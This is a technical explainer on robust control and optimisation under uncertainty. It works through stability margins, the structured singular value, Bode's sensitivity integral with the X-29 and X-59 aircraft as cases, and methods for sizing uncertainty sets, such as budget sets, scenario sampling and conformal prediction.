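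The converse is also true, as NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, demonstrates. If *M* amplifies by more than 1 at some frequency, then there is a Δ smaller than 1 that makes the loop unstable. The proof constructs it. At the frequency in question, Δ is the reciprocal of *M*, so a wave returns from each trip with the same size and timing and never dies out. A suitable combination of an amplifier and a delay is enough to produce this effect. (If *M*'s amplification peaks at exactly 1, the answer depends on whether Δ may reach a size of 1 or has to stay below it.)

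For the multiplicative set, *M* is −*WT*. Here *T* is the complementary sensitivity, *GK*/(1 + *GK*), where *K* is the controller. It describes how closely the output follows a command. *T* is near 1 at frequencies where the loop follows well and near 0 where it hardly responds. The condition for robust stability is therefore that the nominal loop is stable and

|*WT*| < 1 at every frequency.

In the camera example, |*T*| therefore has to be below 1 from 10.5 rad/s upward and below one half from 31.4 rad/s upward. With a gain of *k*, |*T*| is *k*/√(ω² + *k*²), and the condition holds for gains up to about 14.8 per second.

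This answer is exact for the discs but only sufficient for delays. If the only error were a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, the camera would stay stable up to a gain of 15.7, so the condition rules out a gain of 15 that would have worked. This loss is modest, but it is often larger because engineers usually replace the exact *W* with a simple formula that lies above it and suits their design software. For this delay, they could use 0.21ω/√(1 + 0.01ω²), which is about 55% higher than necessary at 10 rad/s and lowers the highest permitted gain to 9.1.

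The condition can catch failures that ordinary testing on the nominal model misses, as an example from the NASA lecture shows. The plant's relative error is 10% for slow changes and reaches 100% near 20 rad/s. A controller that responds to changes up to about 6 rad/s has a peak |*WT*| of 0.3, so it could withstand 3.3 times the uncertainty in the set. A faster controller, which responds to changes up to about 30 rad/s, has a peak of 1.42 and fails the condition. It looks fine on the nominal model, with a phase margin (the extra lag a loop can tolerate) of 76 degrees, but a Δ of size 0.70 makes it oscillate at 199 rad/s. Engineers can put this Δ into a detailed, more realistic simulation to see whether the failure also occurs there.

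### Robust performance

A stable loop can still perform poorly. Engineers usually measure performance with the sensitivity function, *S* = 1/(1 + *GK*), the factor by which the loop shrinks or amplifies disturbances at each frequency. To set a requirement, they choose a second weight, *V*, and demand that |*VS*| < 1. A *V* of 4, for instance, requires the loop to shrink disturbances to less than a quarter of their original size.

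If the plant differs from the nominal model, *S* becomes *S*/(1 + *WT*Δ). The worst Δ makes the denominator as small as possible, which is 1 − |*WT*|. The requirement therefore holds for every plant in the set when

|*VS*| + |*WT*| < 1 at every frequency.

For a single loop with disc-shaped uncertainty, this test is exact, meaning that if a loop fails it, some plant in its set violates the requirement. The condition has the same form as the general requirement that *P*(*e*) ≥ *t* for every *e* in *E*, but engineers can check it with one calculation on the nominal loop instead of checking each member of *E*.

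Suppose that the platform under the camera's rail sways, and that the loop must reduce all swaying slower than 1 rad/s to 25% or less for any delay up to 0.1 seconds. With a gain of 4, the loop is stable for every plant in the set, and the nominal loop lets through 24.3% of the swaying at 1 rad/s. But the sum at that frequency is 0.97 + 0.10 = 1.07, so the loop fails the test, and with the worst plant in the set it lets through 26.9%. A gain of 5 passes, with a sum of 0.88. The discs make this test conservative too, because with a gain of 4 the loop would let through only 24.8% under the worst real delay, which meets the requirement.

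Performance can deteriorate a great deal well before a loop becomes unstable. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (μ)* (2025), a later lecture in the same series, analyses a two-input system that stays stable up to 2.2 times the uncertainty in its set. Even within that set, the largest amplification from command to tracking error rises from 1.13 to 2.16.

### When the uncertainty has structure

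The small-gain theorem is exact when Δ can be any matrix of size 1. If Δ has several blocks, the theorem is only sufficient, because the Δ that makes the loop unstable may have nonzero entries where the engineer's set has zeros. Doyle notes that the test can then be arbitrarily conservative, because *M* can be as large as one likes in examples where no Δ with the right structure causes instability.

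Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure that takes the structure into account, the structured singular value, written μ (mu). Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix *M* as

μ(*M*) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(*I* − *M*Δ) = 0),

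or as 0 if no such Δ exists. When the determinant is zero, a signal can go round the loop and return unchanged, as in the proof of the small-gain theorem. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, which is the most that it can lengthen any vector. The robustness margin is therefore 1/μ at the frequency where μ is highest. If the limit on Δ is a size of 1, the loop is robustly stable exactly when μ stays below 1 at every frequency.

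μ also handles robust performance. The engineer treats the performance requirement as one more uncertain block, a fictitious one that connects the output back to the disturbance. The real system meets its requirement over the whole set exactly when the system with the extra block is robustly stable.

A two-loop example shows how much the structure can matter. Let *T* be the matrix with rows (0.5, 250) and (0, 0.5). A signal injected into either loop returns to that loop at half its size. A signal injected into the second loop also reaches the first at 250 times its size, but no signal passes from the first loop to the second.

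| What the errors may do | μ | Smallest error that makes the loops unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Change the gain of both loops by the same factor | 0.5 | 2 |
| Change the gain of each loop separately | 0.5 | 2 |
| Anything, including carrying signals between the loops | 250 | 0.004 |

If each error stays within its own loop, the factor of 250 does not affect stability, because no signal gets back from the first loop to the second. Each loop then becomes unstable only when its own error doubles the signal, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. But if an error carries just 0.4% of the first loop's signal into the second, *T* returns that portion to the first loop 250 times larger. Since 0.004 × 250 = 1, the signal sustains itself.

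In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht (2026) gives two margins, 2 and 0.004, for a single system whose matrix has eigenvalues of ½ and a largest singular value of about 250. The margins differ only because they assume different sets of possible errors, so a margin is meaningful only when its set is specified. An engineer who reports a margin of 2 for these loops claims, perhaps without noticing, that no signal leaks from one to the other.

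A similar example from NASA includes dynamics. One input of the plant strongly affects both outputs, and the other affects only one. The margin is about 2 for errors within each channel, even if both channels are wrong at once, but 0.196 if errors may couple the channels. Which margin applies can't be determined mathematically, so the lecture leaves the engineer to judge whether the coupling is physically realistic.

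Ruling out coupling doesn't always help. The NASA lecture on unstructured uncertainty also has a simplified model of a spinning satellite that stays stable under all errors smaller than 9.95%. If the gain is 9.95% too high in one channel and 9.95% too low in the other, the satellite reaches the edge of instability without any coupling. Tests of one channel at a time would miss this, because each channel alone tolerates any increase in gain and any decrease short of 100%. This is why NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) describes such tests as potentially "overly optimistic". They resemble the robustness test that tries tilted road signs and dim light only separately.

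All these examples are linear. Recht argues that nonlinear systems are seldom easier to handle, so when a problem appears in a simple linear system, we have reason to expect it in a complicated nonlinear one.

### Calculating μ

μ is defined by the smallest harmful Δ, but a direct search can get stuck on one that isn't the smallest. Engineers therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound on μ. If a Δ with the right structure makes the loop unstable, μ is at least 1 divided by the size of that Δ. The largest singular value is never below μ, so it gives an upper bound, and Packard and Doyle use changes of scale that can lower it without changing μ.

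In the example with two loops, this amounts to changing the units of the second loop. The choice of units doesn't affect stability, and errors that stay within a loop are the same percentage in any unit. Switching the second loop from metres to millimetres multiplies the value of each of its signals by 1,000, which reduces the entry of 250 to 0.25. The largest singular value falls from 250 to 0.64, which guarantees a margin of at least 1/0.64, or 1.56. A factor of a million raises the guarantee to 1.9995, and it approaches the true margin of 2 as the factor grows. The rescaling doesn't work for errors that couple the loops, because changing the units changes the size of those errors.

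Finding the best scale is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. Doyle reports that the resulting bound equals μ if Δ has at most three different blocks, all complex (free to change both the size and the timing of a wave). With more blocks the bound can be too high, but in extensive experiments up to 1985 the gap was never more than about 15%. Real blocks, such as an uncertain mass, are harder, and with more than one of them the bound can be far above μ.

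In practice, the two bounds are often close. In one example from NASA's lecture, a structure vibrates at a nominal 13 rad/s with very little damping, and both the frequency and the damping may be off by up to 20%. One controller responds only weakly to fast changes. The bounds on its margin are 3.170 and 3.177, so it can withstand errors of about 63% in both frequency and damping. Another controller responds faster and contains a filter tuned to cancel the vibration at 13 rad/s. Its margin is between 0.186 and 0.187, far short of the required 1. It becomes unstable if the vibration is at 12.5 rad/s and the damping is slightly low, even though both errors are under 4%.

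The bounds on μ are not guaranteed to be this narrow for every system. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues) proves that computing μ is NP-hard if some or all of the uncertain numbers are real, and concludes that exact methods are probably futile except for small problems. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (1998) extends the NP-hardness result to sets in which every block is complex. If the required margin falls between the two bounds, the engineer doesn't know whether the system meets its requirement. The engineer can split the intervals into smaller ones and calculate bounds for each piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

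## Stability margins and the limits on demanding them

A margin calculated with μ depends on the uncertainty set engineers have written down for one machine. A buyer who wants to specify a margin before anyone has designed the machine needs a more general measure. Flight-control requirements usually use two older measures, the gain margin and the phase margin.

### Gain, phase and distance

Both measures describe what happens to a wave on one trip round the loop, through the controller and the plant. Let *L* = *GK* be the arrow for that trip. The loop subtracts the returning wave, so the dangerous case is a wave that returns at its original size but half a cycle late. Subtracting that wave has the same effect as adding one that is on time, so the wave sustains itself. This case is the point −1 in a plot of the arrows.

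The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before *L* reaches −1, with its phase unchanged. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that brings *L* to −1, with its gain unchanged. The camera on its rail, with a gain of 5 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, becomes unstable at a gain of 15.7 per second, so its gain margin is 3.1. Its phase margin is 61 degrees, which corresponds to a further delay of 0.21 seconds.

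Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives the usual flight-control requirement as margins of ±6 decibels (dB) in gain and ±45 degrees in phase. Since 6 dB is a factor of about 2, the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves, or if its timing shifts by an eighth of a cycle. The limit on lower gains matters for aircraft that are unstable without feedback, because weak feedback can't hold them steady.

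This requirement covers a change in gain or a change in timing, but not both at once. Suppose a loop's arrow has length 1 at a lag of 120 degrees, 0.8 at 165 degrees and 0.25 at 180 degrees. Its phase margin is 60 degrees and its gain margin is 4, or 12 dB, so it passes easily. But a gain 25% too high combined with 15 degrees of extra lag moves the middle arrow to −1, which puts the loop at the edge of instability.

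The shortest distance between *L* and −1 does cover combined changes. Since the sensitivity function is *S* = 1/(1 + *L*), that distance is 1/*M*s, where *M*s is the peak of |*S*| over all frequencies. In the invented loop, the middle arrow is only 0.31 from −1, so *M*s is at least 3.2. Grauer reports that recommended distances elsewhere in aerospace range from 1/2 to 3/4.

A limit on *M*s also guarantees minimum values of the other two margins:

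- the gain can rise by a factor of at least *M*s/(*M*s − 1);
- the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2*M*s)).

An *M*s of 2 therefore guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. To guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees, *M*s must not exceed 1.31. The actual margins may be much larger. The camera's *M*s of 1.59 guarantees a phase margin of only 37 degrees, while its actual phase margin is 61 degrees. Good gain and phase margins, however, put no upper limit on *M*s.

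### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margins

By the mid-1970s, many control theorists had turned from margins to optimisation, mainly using linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The engineer supplies a linear model of the plant, statistics for the random disturbances and measurement noise, and weights that determine how heavily to penalise errors relative to control effort. The method calculates the controller with the lowest expected total penalty. This controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state (such as its positions and speeds) from noisy measurements, with a regulator, which turns the estimate into commands.

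Early applications of LQG control went badly. *Editorial* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes a design study for a Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. The theory guaranteed an optimal controller if the model was accurate enough, but it contained no description of how wrong the model might be.

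Defenders of the method could point out that a regulator has excellent stability margins when it can measure the whole state directly and needs no filter. As Safonov and Fan recount, researchers at MIT proved in 1975 and 1976 that such a system stays stable if the gain in every input channel falls by up to half or rises without limit, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. At the time, nobody had shown whether any guarantee survives when a filter has to estimate the state.

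Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a counterexample and a three-word abstract: "There are none." The plant in the example has two states, one input and one measurement, and it is unstable without feedback. Let *q* be the weight on errors and σ the strength of the disturbances. The loop becomes unstable if the plant's real gain exceeds its nominal value by more than the fraction

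1/(*df*), where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*).

When *q* and σ are both close to zero, this limit is 6.25%, already far less than the factor of 2 in flight-control requirements. It falls to 1% when both are 60 and to 0.01% when both are 9,600. Each controller is optimal for its own weights and disturbances, but the filter's calculations use the nominal gain, and the objective includes no penalty for relying on it. The nominal gain is never exactly right, and the design depends on it more heavily when the designer asks for smaller errors or assumes stronger disturbances.

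The counterexample doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, as users of older methods already did, and suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model. The added noise makes the filter less than optimal for the nominal plant but can make the loop more robust. Doyle (1996) later wrote more bluntly, in *Robust and optimal control*, that the guarantees for regulators without a filter had been "of no practical value" and that the whole idea of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly".

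### Bode's integral

If no method guarantees a margin, a buyer might simply demand one and leave the designers to find a way. A theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945, in a book on amplifiers, limits what they can find. It holds for any linear loop with one input and one output whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

∫ ln|*S*| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles).

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. An unstable pole *p* is the rate at which the plant diverges without feedback, with a small deviation growing as *e*^*pt*. If the plant also oscillates as it diverges, only the growth rate counts. If the plant and controller are both stable, the right-hand side is zero.

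The logarithm of the sensitivity function's magnitude is negative at frequencies where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable plant, any reduction at some frequencies is matched on this logarithmic scale by equal amplification at others, whichever controller the designer chooses. For an unstable plant, total amplification must exceed total reduction. Gunter Stein, who worked on flight control at Honeywell, called the conserved quantity "dirt". His lecture *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989; published as Stein, 2003) compares the control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

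Suppose a loop with a stable plant has to reduce disturbances to a tenth across a band 1 rad/s wide. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the logarithm of the loop's amplification must integrate to 2.3 over the other frequencies. The loop then amplifies disturbances by 26% if the amplification is spread evenly over 10 rad/s, but more than triples them if it is confined to 2 rad/s.

In theory the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite frequency range that it does no harm. But that would require controlling *L* precisely at every frequency, and nobody knows the plant well enough at high frequencies to do so. Stein defines the available bandwidth, Ω*a*, as the frequency up to which engineers can control the loop's shape, and also as the range in which the plant's relative error stays well below 100%. The uncertainty set thus limits the margin that anyone can demand.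 For the camera, the available bandwidth must be below about 10.5 rad/s.

Spacecraft engineers have met the same trade-off in stable systems. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, analyse a controller for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. *M*s is 1.92 at the planned bandwidth (roughly, the speed of response), 1.34 at half that bandwidth and 3.29 at one and a half times it. The faster controllers reject slow friction better but do worse between 1 and 2 rad/s. Ruth and colleagues conclude that a satellite may point most accurately at a bandwidth well below the highest that its gain and phase margins allow.

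### The X-29

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, flew from 1984 to 1992. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag. Lift acts further forward at subsonic speeds, which made the aircraft much more unstable. Stein gives a pole of up to 6 rad/s, at which a small pitching error doubles in 0.12 seconds. He compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

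To estimate the best possible *M*s, Stein assumes a simple shape for |*S*|. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, the limit of good performance, and stays flat at *M*s up to Ω*a*. Above that it is 1. The flat part spreads the dirt as evenly as possible. The area under ln|*S*| is Ω1(ln *M*s − 1) up to Ω1 and (Ω*a* − Ω1) ln *M*s from there to Ω*a*. By Bode's theorem, the two add up to π*p*u, where *p*u is the unstable pole, so

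*M*s = exp[(π*p*u + Ω1)/Ω*a*].

With *p*u = 6, Ω1 = 3 and Ω*a* = 40 rad/s, the exponent is 21.85/40 = 0.546 and *M*s is about 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees. Stein also worked out a more realistic version of the same curve, which gave a phase margin of 35 degrees at most.

The formula also shows how much different changes would have helped. Giving up good performance entirely (Ω1 = 0) would have raised the guaranteed phase margin by less than 3 degrees. Reaching 45 degrees would have required either an available bandwidth of 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had, or an unstable pole of about 2.4 rad/s, which would have meant designing a different aircraft. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

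Nobody did this calculation at the start. Several design teams used automated optimisation methods and argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. None of them could find a controller that met the military specification, and the aircraft flew only because it received special relief from that specification.

Stein's formula limits *M*s, however, and the specification was about gain and phase. A loop with an *M*s of 1.73 may still have a phase margin above 45 degrees, though nothing guarantees it. Grauer rebuilt six detailed models of the X-29 from NASA's records, including its actuators, sensors, filters and delays. Four of them show the pattern:

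| Flight condition and control system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | *M*s | Phase margin | Gain margins (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach, primary | 1.51 | 1.3 | 49° | −9.6, +13.5 |
| Mach 0.70, primary | 2.86 | 1.8 | 45° | −8.6, +8.1 |
| Mach 0.90, primary | 5.12 | 2.7 | 35° | −6.8, +5.0 |
| Mach 0.90, backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | 35° | −4.3, +6.4 |

At Mach 0.70, the aircraft meets the specification even though its *M*s is 1.8. The formula therefore indicated that the requirement would be hard to meet, but did not prove it impossible. In the most unstable condition, the detailed models have phase margins of about 35 degrees, very close to Stein's estimate. This agreement is partly luck, because their *M*s values of 2.7 and 2.0 are clearly worse than 1.73, and with their actual poles the formula predicts an even lower value, about 1.6. Judged by distance from −1, the aircraft was less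 robust than its phase margin or Stein's estimate suggested.

### Where the 40 rad/s came from

The result depends heavily on Ω*a* because Ω*a* divides the whole exponent. Stein chose 40 rad/s because he believed the fuselage of a fighter-sized aircraft starts to bend at about that frequency and that the flight computer, running 80 times a second, could not handle much faster signals. Grauer found that the value was about right but both reasons were wrong. The X-29's structure first vibrated at about 70 rad/s. The computer alternated between pitch and sideways motion, so it updated each only 40 times a second, but even that was fast enough.

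In Grauer's analysis of one backup controller, the main limit on available bandwidth came from the actuators that move the control surfaces. They start to lag at about 20 rad/s, which put the available bandwidth at about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and noise filters lowered it to 16 rad/s. The designers then more than doubled it, to about 40 rad/s, by adding lead compensation, a filter that offsets some of the lag. The choice of controller therefore affected available bandwidth, which Stein had described as a property of the hardware that designers cannot change.

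This makes an early feasibility check less certain. Grauer notes that before the control system existed, an engineer would probably have used the actuator's 20 rad/s. The formula then gives an *M*s of 3.0 and guarantees a phase margin of only 19 degrees. A guaranteed 45 degrees cannot be achieved with either 20 or 40 rad/s, so the warning would have been right. But a buyer who used the lower value to decide how far to relax the requirement would have relaxed it far more than necessary.

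### The X-59

Grauer revisited the X-29 because of a similar problem with the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. The X-59's worst pole is about 3.1 rad/s, roughly half that of the X-29, but this doesn't make it much easier to control because its structure starts to vibrate at 33 rad/s, also about half the X-29's figure. The narrower range between the two frequencies rules out the X-29's simple remedy of adding lead compensation.

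The X-59 project started with the margins that military specifications set for aircraft in general. As its simulations became more detailed, engineers found the margins hard to meet in parts of the planned range of speeds and altitudes. Those margins are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life, but the X-59 is a research aircraft with one mission. The project therefore analysed what this mission needed and set lower margins. Grauer does not give the new values, so readers cannot judge whether they are sensible.

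With an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s, estimated from the hardware, and Ω1 between 1 and 10 rad/s, Stein's formula gives an *M*s between 1.5 and 2.2 at the worst pole. But most of the linear models for 203 flight conditions had higher peaks than the formula predicts for their poles. Grauer also measured gain and phase margins directly from these models. In some conditions they were near 5 dB and 30 degrees, below the usual requirement, but he judged them acceptable. He concludes that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set a design limit, and that engineers should still rely on detailed models and simulations.

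### Checking feasibility and recording relief

Because Bode's integral takes minutes to apply and the X-29 teams argued for years, a rough check is worth doing before anyone compares designs, as long as the result is treated as a reason to investigate. The check works best with a low and a high estimate of each uncertain number. If a requirement looks out of reach across the whole range, the parties can decide early whether to change the machine, buy faster hardware, accept slower performance or relax the margin. Bode's trade-off holds for every linear controller, so a better design method will not remove it.

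A lower margin leaves less room for model errors, so relief is easier to justify when there is good evidence that the model is accurate. The X-29's test team measured the margins in flight. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies, and engineers calculated *L* from the recorded signals. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that the measurements stayed within 1.5 dB and 3 degrees of predictions during the first seven months. The team also had a rule that if they found any unexpected difference, they would not expand to new speeds and altitudes until they understood it.

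Later, engineers used the validated models to trade some of the remaining margin for agility. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, set nominal minimums of 6 dB for gain margin and 40 degrees for phase margin, and adjusted the controller's gains to double the aircraft's pitch acceleration. Pilots liked the result, but the phase margin in flight was well below the prediction. Bosworth and Cox suspected that one set of control surfaces had reached its maximum speed, an effect that even their nonlinear simulation had not predicted. They also noted that the X-29's accepted margins were well below what a production fighter would need.

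Stability margins describe small movements, so they don't account for limits on how fast actuators can move. Actuators with limited power can't stabilise an unstable aircraft after a large enough disturbance, whatever its margins. Stein cites a prototype Saab JAS-39 Gripen that crashed on landing in February 1989. Press reports blamed how its control laws behaved when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. Anyone who requires a margin therefore also has to specify how large the commands and disturbances may be.

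A record of relief from a requirement should state the original requirement, the new value, the conditions in which it applies, the cause of the shortfall, and the evidence that the lower value is safe enough. For the X-29, relief on phase margin could have been limited to higher speeds, because both control systems had more than 45 degrees on the landing approach. It could also have been limited to research flights and made conditional on in-flight measurement.

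The cause is worth recording even when everyone agrees on the number, because it determines when the relief should end. If the record for the X-29 had given Stein's explanation, a later team might have stiffened the fuselage or bought a faster computer and expected to meet the full specification. On Grauer's analysis, neither change would have helped much, but faster actuators would have been a good reason to reconsider the relief.

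## How large to make the uncertainty set

The guarantees for the camera on its rail assume that the delay never exceeds 0.1 seconds. If the delay can reach 0.35 seconds, a gain of 5 makes the loop unstable, and calculations that use the 0.1-second bound won't reveal this. Raising the bound to 0.5 seconds to be safe makes the requirement impossible to meet. With a 0.5-second delay, cutting slow swaying to 25% takes a gain of at least 4.4, but the loop becomes unstable at 3.1. No gain meets the requirement if the bound is above about 0.37 seconds.

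The set should therefore contain the conditions that can occur and little else. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) require a robust decision to meet a threshold over the whole set and to have a cost close to that of the best decision for the true conditions. The gap between the two costs, called the price of robustness, measures the loss from conservatism.

### Tolerances and measured errors

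The easiest limits to find are in the parts' data sheets. Suppose the camera's sensor adds 10 to 30 milliseconds of delay, its computer up to 20 and its motor drive 20 to 50. The total is at most 100 milliseconds, assuming that the figures still hold when the parts are old or cold and that nothing else adds delay. The limit may also be conservative, because the three maxima might never coincide.

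When no documents give the size of the error, engineers measure it. They might test 20 motors, find the largest relative error at each frequency, and set the weight *W* to that value. A 21st motor from the same production line is as likely as any other to have the largest error of the 21 at a given frequency, so its error there exceeds *W* with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Across ten frequencies, the chance that it exceeds *W* at least once could be as high as 48%. Engineers can add a safety factor, but they have to choose its size by judgement.

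### What data can show about a set

Model validation tests a proposed uncertainty set against recorded data. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, ask whether some error Δ of size at most 1, together with some noise within its own limit, could have produced exactly the recorded output. If not, the data contradict the set. If so, the set is consistent with that experiment, but the next may still contradict it. Smith and Doyle call the term "validation" misleading because an experiment can only invalidate a model.

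Suppose the computer commands the camera to move at 50 centimetres per second and the sensor records 46. A set with gain errors up to 5% and noise up to 1 centimetre per second allows readings only down to 46.5, so it is too small. Raising either the gain error limit to 6% or the noise limit to 1.5 centimetres per second would account for the reading, but a gain error can make the loop unstable, while added noise can't. Because more than one choice of bounds fits the data, Smith and Doyle call the choice "poorly posed", and they knew of no systematic theory for making it. More experiments help because at 100 centimetres per second, for example, a gain error would cause twice the discrepancy, while the noise would probably stay the same.

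Smith and Doyle assumed measurements at separate frequencies. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) developed tests that work directly on signals recorded over time.

Engineers can also use validation to propose a set. Waszak and Andrisani (1999), in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation*, search at each frequency for the smallest uncertainty weights and disturbances that reproduce the data, and demonstrate the method on a mass-spring-damper system. They acknowledge that nobody can prove that the resulting set covers the real system, or that everything in it can happen. A set fitted to a few gentle experiments will probably be too small.

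The same test can run while a machine is in use. Smith and Doyle suggest that a steady increase in the Δ needed to explain the readings may mean that the machine is wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean that something has failed. A requirement could include this kind of monitoring to detect when the system has left its uncertainty set.

### Boxes, budgets and ellipsoids

Robust optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best decision that satisfies its constraints for every member of an uncertainty set. Suppose a van carries 100 parcels labelled 10 kilograms, and each label may be wrong by up to 1 kilogram either way. A box set lets every error take any value in its interval, so the van must be able to carry 1,100 kilograms, even though it is unlikely that all 100 labels are 1 kilogram too low.

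Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less conservative set in 2004. Their budget set keeps the limit on each error but also requires the sizes of all *n* errors, as fractions of their limits, to add up to at most Γ. With Γ = 30, the worst case is 30 parcels that are each 1 kilogram too heavy, so the van needs a capacity of 1,030 kilograms. If the errors are independent and average zero, the probability of an overload is at most

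exp(−Γ²/2*n*) = exp(−900/200) ≈ 1.1%.

This bound is conservative. If every label is wrong by exactly 1 kilogram, with either direction equally likely, the true probability is about 0.09%. The budget needed for a given bound grows only with the square root of *n*. For 10,000 parcels, Γ = 300 gives the same 1.1%, which is protection against 3% of the errors instead of 30%. For 10 parcels, the same bound requires Γ = 9.5, which is hardly better than the box.

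The budget set may contain none of the errors that actually occur. When every label is wrong by 1 kilogram, the sizes of the errors add up to 100, far above the limit of 30. The van is still usually safe because errors in opposite directions cancel, and a budget of 30 covers what is usually left. The probability therefore applies only to this one constraint, so a planner with 20 constraints can only be sure that the chance of breaking at least one is below about 22%. The bound also fails if the errors have a common cause. For example, if a faulty scale at the depot reads 1 kilogram low for every parcel, the load is 1,100 kilograms.

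An ellipsoidal set limits the sum of the squared errors. If planners also keep the limit on each error, the ellipsoidal set lies inside a budget set with the same bound, so it is never more conservative. For the van, both give 1,030 kilograms. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) prove in *Robust optimization* that linear problems stay linear with box or budget sets, while ellipsoidal sets turn them into quadratic problems that computers can still solve efficiently.

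They also measured how much performance was lost by making the design of a 40-ring antenna robust. The designer gives each ring a weight so that the antenna's response is between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as low as possible in most others. They simulated 100 antennas with random errors in the weights. Both robust designs assumed errors of up to 0.1%.

| Design | Unwanted response, no errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
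|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

No ring's own response exceeds π, or about 3.14, so errors of 0.1% can add up to 536 only if the sizes of the weights total more than 170,000. The nominal design depends on these huge weights cancelling almost exactly. The ellipsoidal design has 3.6 times the nominal design's calculated unwanted response and the box design about six times, but nobody could build an antenna that achieves the nominal figure of 0.018. Comparing the two robust designs is more useful. The box design has about 70% more unwanted response than the ellipsoidal one, but it kept the wanted response within its limits even with 2% errors, while the ellipsoidal design went outside them by up to 0.009.

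Robustness can also require almost no loss in performance. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear optimisation problems. When the uncertain numbers were changed at random by up to 0.01%, the standard solution missed some constraint by more than 50% of the required value in 13 of the 90 problems. The paper reports that robust solutions to the NETLIB problems had objective values almost as good as those of the standard solutions.

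### Random scenarios

In the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, the designer draws *N* random conditions from records or a simulator and finds the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. The designer doesn't need a formula for the set.

In a convex problem with *d* adjustable numbers, at most *d* of the *N* sampled conditions determine the best design, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. If a new condition comes from the same source, the design can fail under it only if it would be one of the conditions that determine the best design for all *N* + 1. At most *d* conditions do so, and each of the *N* + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of failure is at most *d*/(*N* + 1).

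That is an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn, including unlucky ones. To keep the failure probability at or below ε, except for a chance β that the sample is misleading, it is enough to draw

*N* ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + *d*).

With ε = 1%, β = one in a million and *d* = 5, this is 200 × 18.8, or 3,764 samples. Lowering β to one in a billion adds fewer than 1,400 samples, but halving ε doubles the number. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) applies a sharper formula to its own method, which reduces 3,764 to about 2,330. If the design were already finished, 1,375 tests without a failure would support the same claim. The extra samples are needed because the same data are used to choose the design.

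The method assumes the samples are independent and come from the conditions the system will meet. It also allows failures in up to 1% of cases, however severe, which may be acceptable for overloaded vans but not for aircraft landings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends the argument about the 21st motor to the errors of any prediction model, including a neural network. The user measures the model's error on *N* cases outside its training data and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, the bound is the error at rank (1 − δ)(*N* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and δ = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and the next error exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. A bound at this δ requires at least 19 cases.

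This is true only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank. Independent measurements under constant conditions are exchangeable. But if all the old errors come from summer and the new one from winter, cold grease might put every winter error above the bound. An attacker who looks for inputs with large errors also breaks the assumption.

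The 5% is again an average over possible sets of measurements. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the distribution for a fixed set. With 99 cases, the bound has a 2.5% chance of covering less than 90% of new errors.

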